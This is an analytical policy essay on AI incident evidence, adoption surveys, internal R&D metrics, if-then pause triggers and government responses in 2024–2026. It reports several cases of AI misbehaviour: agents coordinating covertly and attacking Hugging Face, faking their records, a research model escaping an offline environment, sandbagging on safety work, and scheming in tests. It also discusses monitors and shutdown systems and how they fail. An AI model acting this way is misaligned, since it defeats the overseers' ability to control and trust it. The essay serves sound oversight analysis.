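One result in developers' own figures resembles the O-ring finding. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had used an improvised message board while working on 898 test tasks. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any model, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. This result comes from one developer's test and concerns forbidden communication rather than attacks. But it suggests that impossible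 tasks are a dangerous condition that developers can look for and remove, just as NASA could have waited for warmer weather.

The later steps are harder to estimate because the safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose an agent has escaped its test environment and three safeguards remain, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be good at defeating the other safeguards. If it beats each of them half the time, the chance is 1 in 8. Reactors have shared failures too, such as a flood that disables several pumps, but an AI agent can learn to fake its records, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

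Developers could measure some of these chances by replaying an incident many times in simulation with the remaining safeguards in place, much as Järviniemi and colleagues reran the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. This would work best for hacking, where every step happens on a computer, and worst for a lasting loss of human control, because nobody can yet describe the chain of events with any confidence. A precursor model could supply some data for the early steps and show which later steps still depended on judgment.

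### Who gains from the limits

A clean record like the one NetChoice cited against SB 1047 is evidence against a high yearly risk from the models of that time. It is very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000, and almost no evidence about the more capable models that came later.

Rising totals don't give much support to campaigners who warn of catastrophe either. Help Net Security reports that a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026. Most of these have no known path to a catastrophe, and the total would grow with use even if every system became a little safer. The count may justify action on fraud or bad chatbot advice, which the incidents directly show.

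A single well-investigated incident can be more useful than either total. The Hugging Face attack proved that agents meant to work separately can find a way to coordinate. No statistical test was needed, because one case refutes the claim that something can't happen. Supporters of evidence-first policy are therefore right to want incident reports, so long as they use them mainly to learn how things fail. If they wait for a trend in catastrophes, several catastrophes will have to happen first.

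The uncertainty usually favours developers, because the government mostly bears the burden of proof. Incident counts could rarely show the imminent catastrophic risk that an order under the FRONTIER Act would require. Replaying an incident and measuring how often each remaining safeguard fails might show it.

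## Measuring how widely AI is used

An incident count means little without an estimate of how much people use AI, so supporters of evidence-first policy want governments to measure adoption. Adoption data also show where harm could occur. If few hospitals let AI diagnose patients, AI can't yet have misdiagnosed many people. The same data can be used to test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Much of their case for learning before acting depends on that claim.

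### What the surveys record

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the bureau asks 1.2 million businesses, in rotation, whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that did at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

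Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys only firms with at least ten employees and asks whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. In 2025, 20 percent used at least one, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 23 percent of businesses used some form of AI in September 2025, up from 9 percent two years before.

Household surveys question workers instead of firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask 5,000 to 6,000 Americans each quarter whether they use generative AI for their jobs. In November 2025 about 41 percent of the workforce used it for work, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

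AI companies have the most detailed records, but only of their own customers. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble. In its first edition, in February 2025, 37 percent of conversations concerned computing and mathematical jobs, which employ about 3 percent of American workers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that OpenAI and three universities measured use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Counting tokens gives great weight to heavy users, since one agent running overnight can produce more text than a thousand people asking short questions.

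### Why the rates disagree

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys of AI adoption from the end of 2025. The rate was 18 percent in the Census Bureau's survey, 41 percent in a household survey, and 78 percent in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

All three could be true of the same economy. Imagine 100 firms with 1,000 workers, where 95 firms have three workers each and the other five have 143 each. If 13 small firms and all five large ones use AI, 18 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 75 percent of workers. If 54 percent of their staff use it, 41 percent of all workers do. And if each user spends two hours of a 40-hour week on it, people use AI in 2 percent of working hours.

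| Survey | What it counts | Rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms of any size that use AI | 18% | December 2025 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Eurostat | Firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 20% | 2025 |
| UK Office for National Statistics | Businesses that use AI | 23% | September 2025 |
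| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Atlanta Fed | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Atlanta Fed, language models only | Workers whose firm uses them, according to executives | 54% | November 2025 |

Allen thinks most of the 60-point gap between the Census and Atlanta figures probably comes from which firms the surveys sample and whether they count firms or workers. But a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weights the bureau's data by employment and gets 32 percent, so weighting accounts for about 14 of the 60 points.

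Much of the rest probably comes from the questions and the people answering them. The Atlanta survey lists seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, which may remind executives of uses they would otherwise forget. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. About a tenth of Census survey respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI.

A change in a survey's wording can also look like growth in AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". Allen's figures imply that just under 10 percent of firms reported using AI in September and 18 percent by the end of the year. Reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5 to 12 percent. A regulator who divided AI incidents by the number of firms using AI would have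 seen the rate of harm fall by almost half, even if only the question had changed.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Europe's AI adoption rate of 20 percent looks higher than America's 18 percent, but Eurostat doesn't survey firms with fewer than five employees, which make up about 57 percent of American firms.

### Is AI spreading slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that new technologies take decades to spread because organisations change slowly. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of those adults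 used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours in August 2024.

Later surveys give their argument some support. In November 2025, 12 percent of American workers used generative AI every day, up from about 9 percent a year earlier. In the Atlanta survey, the largest group of respondents used AI for an hour a week or less. But "decades" is a vague prediction, and AI use of some kind is growing faster than it suggests. The Census rate rose by about three percentage points in the first half of 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, though few might depend on it.

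The surveys also provide little information about the uses that matter most for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that drafts letters with a chatbot and one that lets a model decide which patients need urgent treatment would both report to the Census Bureau that they use AI. To test the prediction, statisticians would have to ask what decisions the AI makes and who checks them.

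### What governments do with the numbers

Allen says adoption data can help economic officials judge how AI will affect productivity and jobs, whether the huge investment in it can last, and which sectors it may disrupt. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, another US statistical agency, compared firms' forecasts of AI use with actual use six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter, but it rose by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were nearly right, so a government could now use them as six months' warning of changes in AI use.

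States use the federal data too. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses responses to extra questions about AI that the Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. It notes that manufacturing, a key industry in the state, ranks in the lower half of sectors for AI adoption.

Governments often treat adoption as a goal. The EU wants 75 percent of its firms to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030, and it judges progress partly by Eurostat's figures. Officials who have to raise adoption have little reason to ask which uses are dangerous.

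The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs with data they already collect, and called for a Labor Department research hub on the subject. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would go further and require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Both would improve the evidence on jobs, but neither would reveal how AI developers use their own models.

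### A model can matter before it spreads

Adoption figures are least informative about catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model can do damage while hardly anyone is using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of the models behind them had no customers.

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better task selection rather than more capable agents.

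The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median in mid-August at a little over $600. The median doubled about twice in two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

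No public survey could detect this growth, because OpenAI and its researchers would have given the same answers in 2024. The Census Bureau counts OpenAI as one business that uses AI, the same as a bakery that asks a chatbot to write its menu. A household survey would count each researcher as one worker who uses generative AI.

The growth also weakens the slow-diffusion claim where it matters most, inside AI developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that median use among its research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, and that even its legal department's use rose 13-fold. The rest of the economy is far behind. For example, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95 percent of active users within the company use plugins, which connect agents to a firm's data and tools, compared with 9 percent at typical client firms. So an organisation with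 enough motive can change its habits in months, and AI developers have the strongest motive to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research in a laboratory doesn't speed up the wider economy, since they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. But a developer that lets thousands of agents write its code and run its experiments has deployed them, with access to some of the most sensitive computer systems in the world. Faster research also gives institutions less time to respond. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If that pace held and applied to dangerous abilities, then during the 24 months a law might take to pass, those abilities would improve as much as they would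 have in almost four years at the old rate.

METR's estimate is uncertain because it did not come from a controlled experiment. Outsiders also can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### Where adoption data still help

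Surveys are still useful for assessing dangers that grow with the number of users, including some forms of misuse. If one person in ten million would try to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, a model with 500 million users would have about 50 such users, and a model with a million would probably have none. User numbers are only a rough guide, because people with such plans seek out the tools they need and may start using them earlier than others.

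The more useful figure for misuse may be how many defenders have adopted AI, since attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations. A survey could measure the share of hospitals, water companies and banks that use AI to find and fix flaws in their software. If attackers can use a new model's hacking ability within weeks but most utilities take years to adopt the matching defence, a government has a reason to delay the model's general release.

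Surveys could also measure how much an economy depends on a single supplier, for instance whether most hospitals use the same model. The adoption rate alone would not show this, and a question about suppliers would add little to a survey's cost.

Adoption data are close to what governments need for dealing with economic shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriters and translators, have already lost many jobs. Adoption figures by industry and task can show where similar losses might come next, early enough for governments to fund retraining. They help less if the shock comes from a sudden improvement in what AI can do, since past surveys can't show how quickly firms will respond to a new model.

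### What a measure of internal use would record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for AI developers to track. It recommends that governments collect four of them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry: how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert research, how a company divides its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes to computing rather than staff.

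The measures are more informative together than separately. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more errors in its work, the company's oversight may be falling behind. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. They suggest measuring it by the share of AI-written code and analysis found to be defective and by the time researchers spend on supervision.

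Developers already publish some of these figures, as Anthropic did in September 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic calculated the share of its research that Claude leads. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records. One copy of Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy.

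| What to record | Published example |
|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads under human supervision | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Success on delegated tasks, by length | 46% for two to four hours at OpenAI in October 2026 |
| Amount of agent work for each researcher | 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day at OpenAI in October 2026 |
| Actions that a monitor blocks | About 1 in 47,000 at Anthropic in August 2026 |
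| Flagged transcripts that people review | About 50 of the 100,000 flagged each week at Anthropic |

Anthropic's 26 percent is the share of all its research work that Claude leads, while OpenAI's 46 percent is the rate at which agents succeed at the work staff choose to give them. To compare the companies, a regulator would have to impose common definitions, as the Census Bureau does for firms.

The figures also need outside checks. Anthropic used its own model to judge how much its own model does. A low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block. Asking staff isn't a good substitute, since METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees gave little evidence about risk, partly because its questions were too coarse. Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor measurements like these.

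A legal duty to report internal AI use would face less resistance than most AI rules. OpenAI argued in its September report that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. California could ask large developers to add to the risk summaries they already send the state how much they use AI internally and the date each model was first used inside the company.

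## Agreeing in advance what evidence will trigger action

Measurements protect people only if someone acts on them, and people who disagree about AI's dangers usually also disagree about which measurements are alarming. An if-then rule is meant to settle that disagreement early by committing a government or company to take a specified action if specified evidence appears.

Suppose one legislator sees a 5 percent chance that AI will be running whole research programmes without people by 2029, and another sees a 60 percent chance. They will not agree on a limit today. But the first expects little burden from a rule that applies only once such a system exists, and the second expects to need it, so both can vote for it. This is why the 2024 proposal included a blueprint of responses to different conditions. The compromise fails if they would interpret the same evidence differently, so the main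 task is to choose evidence that leaves little room for interpretation.

### Triggers outside AI

In 2008 Switzerland put a levy of 12 francs a tonne on carbon dioxide from heating fuels, and its rules raised the levy whenever emissions missed a set target. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a new climate law. The levy still rose automatically to 120 francs the following January, because emissions had missed the target in the old law.

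The US Federal Reserve had more trouble with its indicator. In December 2012 it said it would keep interest rates near zero at least until unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, provided that forecast inflation stayed at or below 2.5 percent. By early 2014 unemployment had fallen to 6.7 percent, partly because people had stopped looking for work, and the Fed replaced the threshold with a broad judgment. The change was probably right, because the unemployment rate no longer measured the economy's health as well as the Fed had hoped, but it also shows how easily an institution can abandon a threshold just before reaching it.

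A trigger can also be too strict. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds that were supposed to send money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. An Ebola epidemic then killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the bonds did not pay out because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For Covid, they paid out only after the virus had spread around the world.

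### From tripwires to company frameworks

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for such rules in AI in his 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Under the rules he describes, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. He wanted companies to try out imperfect versions of these rules voluntarily, so that regulators could later copy ones that had been tested.

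Companies had already started setting thresholds for action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in their safety frameworks the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

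OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. At "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and at "Critical", it must have them while it is still developing the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

### The parts of a working trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, and a margin for measurement error. It also needs rules on who measures the indicator, who declares the threshold met, what action must follow and by when, and what would end the restriction. The table sets out one possible trigger for AI that speeds up AI research.

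| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How fast a developer's models are improving, compared with the rate before AI did much of the research |
| Threshold | Three times the old rate |
| Margin | The rule applies once the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval reaches three |
| Who measures | An outside assessor with the developer's full data, every three months |
| Who declares it met | A government agency, within seven days. A missing estimate counts as a crossing |
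| Action | The developer stops using its strongest models to build their successors, except in safety and security work |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the declaration |
| Conditions for lifting | The developer's monitors catch all of 300 sabotage attempts that the assessor has planted, and the agency confirms the result |

The threshold of three is a judgment call. At three times the old pace, the 24 months a law might take to pass would bring what used to be six years of progress.

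The margin matters as much as the threshold because it sets the burden of proof. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so this rule would not yet apply. If the interval kept the same proportions, the rule would apply at an estimate of about 2.0, while an agency that had to show that even the lower end of the interval was above three would have to wait for an estimate of 3.8.

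The last row uses the rule of three. If the monitors miss none of 300 planted attempts, their true miss rate is probably below 1 percent, assuming the planted attempts are as hard to catch as a model's own. Without a condition like this, a developer wouldn't know what work would end the restriction, and an agency could extend it indefinitely.

### Thresholds that companies crossed or rewrote

In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them, and OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risk that year. Under this practice, an inconclusive test counts as crossing the threshold for safeguards, which reverses the usual default.

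It also spread because the tests became too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how researchers had built ever harder tests to show what models could not do, and how by early 2026 models were reaching the limit of what even METR's suite of long tasks could measure. A perfect score establishes a model's minimum level of ability but not its maximum. The companies' caution was sensible, but if every test is too easy, every model might be dangerous, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

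Companies have also loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic capability and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Anthropic maintains that its commitment to scaling AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both changes responded to a real problem, but they weakened the companies' promises as models were approaching the thresholds.

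The thresholds have still mattered. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for its ability to improve AI and Critical for hacking. The most informative test of a threshold so far came in August, when OpenAI first had reason to think a model had reached Critical.

### The August pause

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The other reason for the slowdown was the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

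According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to release and held back its largest planned run for longer. Before restarting, it had to isolate the computers that run code written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet, and extend monitoring to all training and testing in which capable models used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

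OpenAI also adopted a small if-then rule for its own staff. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is better specified than most of the company's framework, since it sets a deadline and defaults to a pause when the teams are unsure.

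OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In simulated hacking tests with impossible or very hard tasks, an earlier model had tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

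Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and that it had never before paused for safety reasons. The commitment therefore had some effect, and the company acted on a preliminary finding instead of waiting for certainty. But it stopped only some of the work, and it alone decided when the threshold was met and when the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would have kept the run paused if the model had failed the tests.

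### The September pause and the broken switch

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline, using a gap in the network filters to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

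OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October. To restart, it had to confirm that its fixes worked and complete more adversarial testing. It would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a fresh run with better alignment training. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

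An incident, rather than a capability threshold, triggered this pause. Incidents are easier to observe than capabilities, but they reveal a danger only after something has gone wrong.

By November, OpenAI had built some of what was missing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Research models train without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out of the test environments. Before employees get a model, OpenAI checks how it behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically pauses the model's work.

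OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halting system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops output if Control Room goes down, which directly addresses September's failure. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. In September those steps took 18 minutes, and August's rule allows 30 minutes for the decision alone. Regular drills that ran from the first sign of trouble to the halt would show how long the whole process takes.

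### Measuring capability to set the pace

In 2026 developers and legislators began to discuss "pacing", which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. A pacing rule needs an indicator of how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

Kaplan's December post for Anthropic makes training compute and pretraining loss, the two simplest candidates for a trigger, look weak. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A regulator could therefore limit computing power to slow research down, as long as it measured the models some other way.

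By contrast, OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would use pretraining loss to help decide when a model needs a safety check. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI would use perplexity, a restatement of pretraining loss, alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI left open where the first threshold lies, what would count as passing, and who would decide.

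| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer knows it before training | Better algorithms make it outdated |
| Pretraining loss or perplexity | Cheap, and gives a continuous curve | Misses later gains from reinforcement learning |
| Length of task a model can complete | Has a meaning outside the test | Strong models exhaust the tasks |
| Index of many benchmarks | Covers gains from any method | Its units may not be equal |
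| Speed of AI progress at a developer | Closest to the danger itself | Depends on company data |

The third measure, from METR, rates a task by how long a human programmer needs for it. The newsletter Understanding AI gives figures of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic used a version of it to look for a jump in the pace of progress.

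*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that work, estimates that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview gained about 8 points on its predecessor in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six. Anthropic estimates that the yearly pace rose 1.86 times, from 15.5 to 28.8 points, if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times, to 67.4 points, if it began with Opus 4.6. A rule triggered by a doubling of the pace would therefore have applied only if the analyst chose Opus 4.6 as the turning point, so the rule would have to fix that choice in advance.

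The same figures show how early a threshold has to be. Suppose the danger begins at 200 points and a developer needs six months to build safeguards. At the old pace, the threshold should be about 192. At 28.8 points a year it should be 186, and at 67.4 it should be 166, only slightly above Mythos Preview's score of about 161. If the threshold stayed at 192 while scores rose by 67.4 points a year, the developer might have only six weeks.

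Gregory Lewis objects in *General capability* (2026) that no such scale has equal units, so nobody can say whether a gain of 8 points means the same amount of progress at 150 as at 100. He is right that this undermines claims about smooth or exponential growth. But a threshold only needs a scale that puts models in roughly the right order and has some tested connection to the danger, such as what models at that score have been able to do. The example rule relies on a ratio of speeds, so it is more vulnerable to his objection than a simple threshold would be.

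### Where triggers can fail

A danger may appear before the indicator meant to signal it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built to work alone for long periods had got around its restrictions during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access under closer monitoring. Unexpected incidents should therefore count as triggers, and developers should widen access to a model in stages so that the first surprise happens among a few monitored users. This works for failures that start small, but only a generous safety margin would help with an ability that is catastrophic the first time someone uses it.

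A model may also underperform on a test because it recognises the test or objects to the work. Testers can train a copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out hidden skills, and treat signs of test recognition as a reason to widen the margin. The example rule avoids part of the problem because it measures research as it happens, and a model that deliberately did poor work would also speed up research less. But a model could still work hard on making AI more capable and badly on making it safe, as GPT-6 Astra did, so the monitors should have to pass a test of their own.

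Self-grading is harder to fix voluntarily. The assessors OpenAI invited in November can examine its models and report what they find, but the company still decides whether a threshold has been met. It could hand that decision to an outside body by contract, but it could later cancel the contract, so only a law can make the arrangement binding.

The first company to stop risks losing ground to its competitors. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported, and neither company stopped altogether. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but nobody outside could compare the two companies' safeguards. Shared thresholds would reduce the disadvantage of stopping, since rivals would have to stop at the same point. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down carries legal risk, and TechSpot reports that Altman's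 support for a slowdown has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that pacing needs government intervention as well as joint action by the laboratories.

Companies can choose indicators, run early-warning tests and build halt systems without legislation. A law is needed to bind every competitor, to provide a measurer and a judge that companies can't dismiss, and to stop a company that refuses to halt. The EU already has part of that last power. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that since August 2026 the EU has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market. That power doesn't cover training runs outside the EU or models that a company uses only internally.

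A law should also protect triggers from last-minute changes. California's SB 53 lets a developer loosen its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. A legislature could let changes that tighten a trigger take effect at once, and impose a six-month delay on changes that loosen it unless an outside body agrees that the old indicator has stopped working. Under such a rule, the Fed could still have dropped its unemployment threshold, but it would have had to persuade an outside body or wait six months.

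## How governments responded to the evidence of 2024 to 2026

In the two years after Newsom's veto, governments received findings about dangerous skills and misbehaviour in tests and, from the summer of 2026, reports of real incidents. They often responded within months, but most responses left compliance to the companies.

### The record by date

In December 2024 Apollo Research reported, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, that five of the six models it tested deceived people or undermined oversight in some scenarios to pursue a goal the testers had set. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

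The table pairs these and later pieces of evidence with the next relevant government action.

| Evidence | Government action | Time between | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024: models scheme in Apollo's tests | July 2025: EU code of practice tells companies to guard against such behaviour | 7 months | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act |
| May 2025: Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons | September 2025: California enacts SB 53 | 4 months | Binding, but mostly disclosure |
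| November 2025: hackers use Claude against about 30 targets | June 2026: executive order on testing models before release | 7 months | Voluntary |
| June 2026: officials learn of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | 12 June: Commerce Department bars all foreign users | Days | Binding, lifted after 18 days |
| June 2026: OpenAI shows officials GPT-5.6 | By 25 June: White House asks OpenAI to limit the release | Up to a month | A request |
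| July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 29 September: White House accord with six companies | 2½ months | Voluntary |
| 8 October 2026: State Department learns that a Claude model filed visa applications | 9 October: White House officials tell companies that notifying the government is "not optional" | 1 day | No stated penalty |
| Late 2026: AI finds weaknesses in encryption | 2 December: National Security Agency urges a faster switch to newer standards | Action came before the public announcement | Guidance for sensitive networks |

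The dates alone don't prove that the evidence caused these responses. The connection is clearest for SB 53, because the California report behind it discussed Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4. It is weakest for the June executive order, which may have been a response more to newer models than to the Chinese hackers.

California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois was the last, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Legislators there acted on tests and forecasts, without waiting for an accident. But by early December 2026, no American legislature had enacted a new limit on frontier developers in response to the real incidents.

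### The models withdrawn in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a framework to check advanced models for national security risks before release. Participation was voluntary, and developers who took part would give the government up to 30 days' early access, according to Fortune (2026). Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic's two strongest models off the market. The Associated Press described this in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

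According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for everyone. Fable had become generally available that week, while Anthropic had limited Mythos, the more capable version, to a small group because of the model's hacking skills.

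The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order therefore lasted 18 days. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) counts twenty days off the market, which is right if you include both the first and last days.

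The order rested on very little evidence that anyone outside the government could examine. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, but said they had described it only verbally. It understood the method to be essentially asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government didn't offer a different one in its letter.

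The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires an export licence without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal publication Just Security. Lawfare, another legal publication, called the framework at least "facially plausible".

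*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but covered foreigners of every nationality. It also treated using a model as exporting it. American law counts giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export, but only if the technology itself is released. A customer who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

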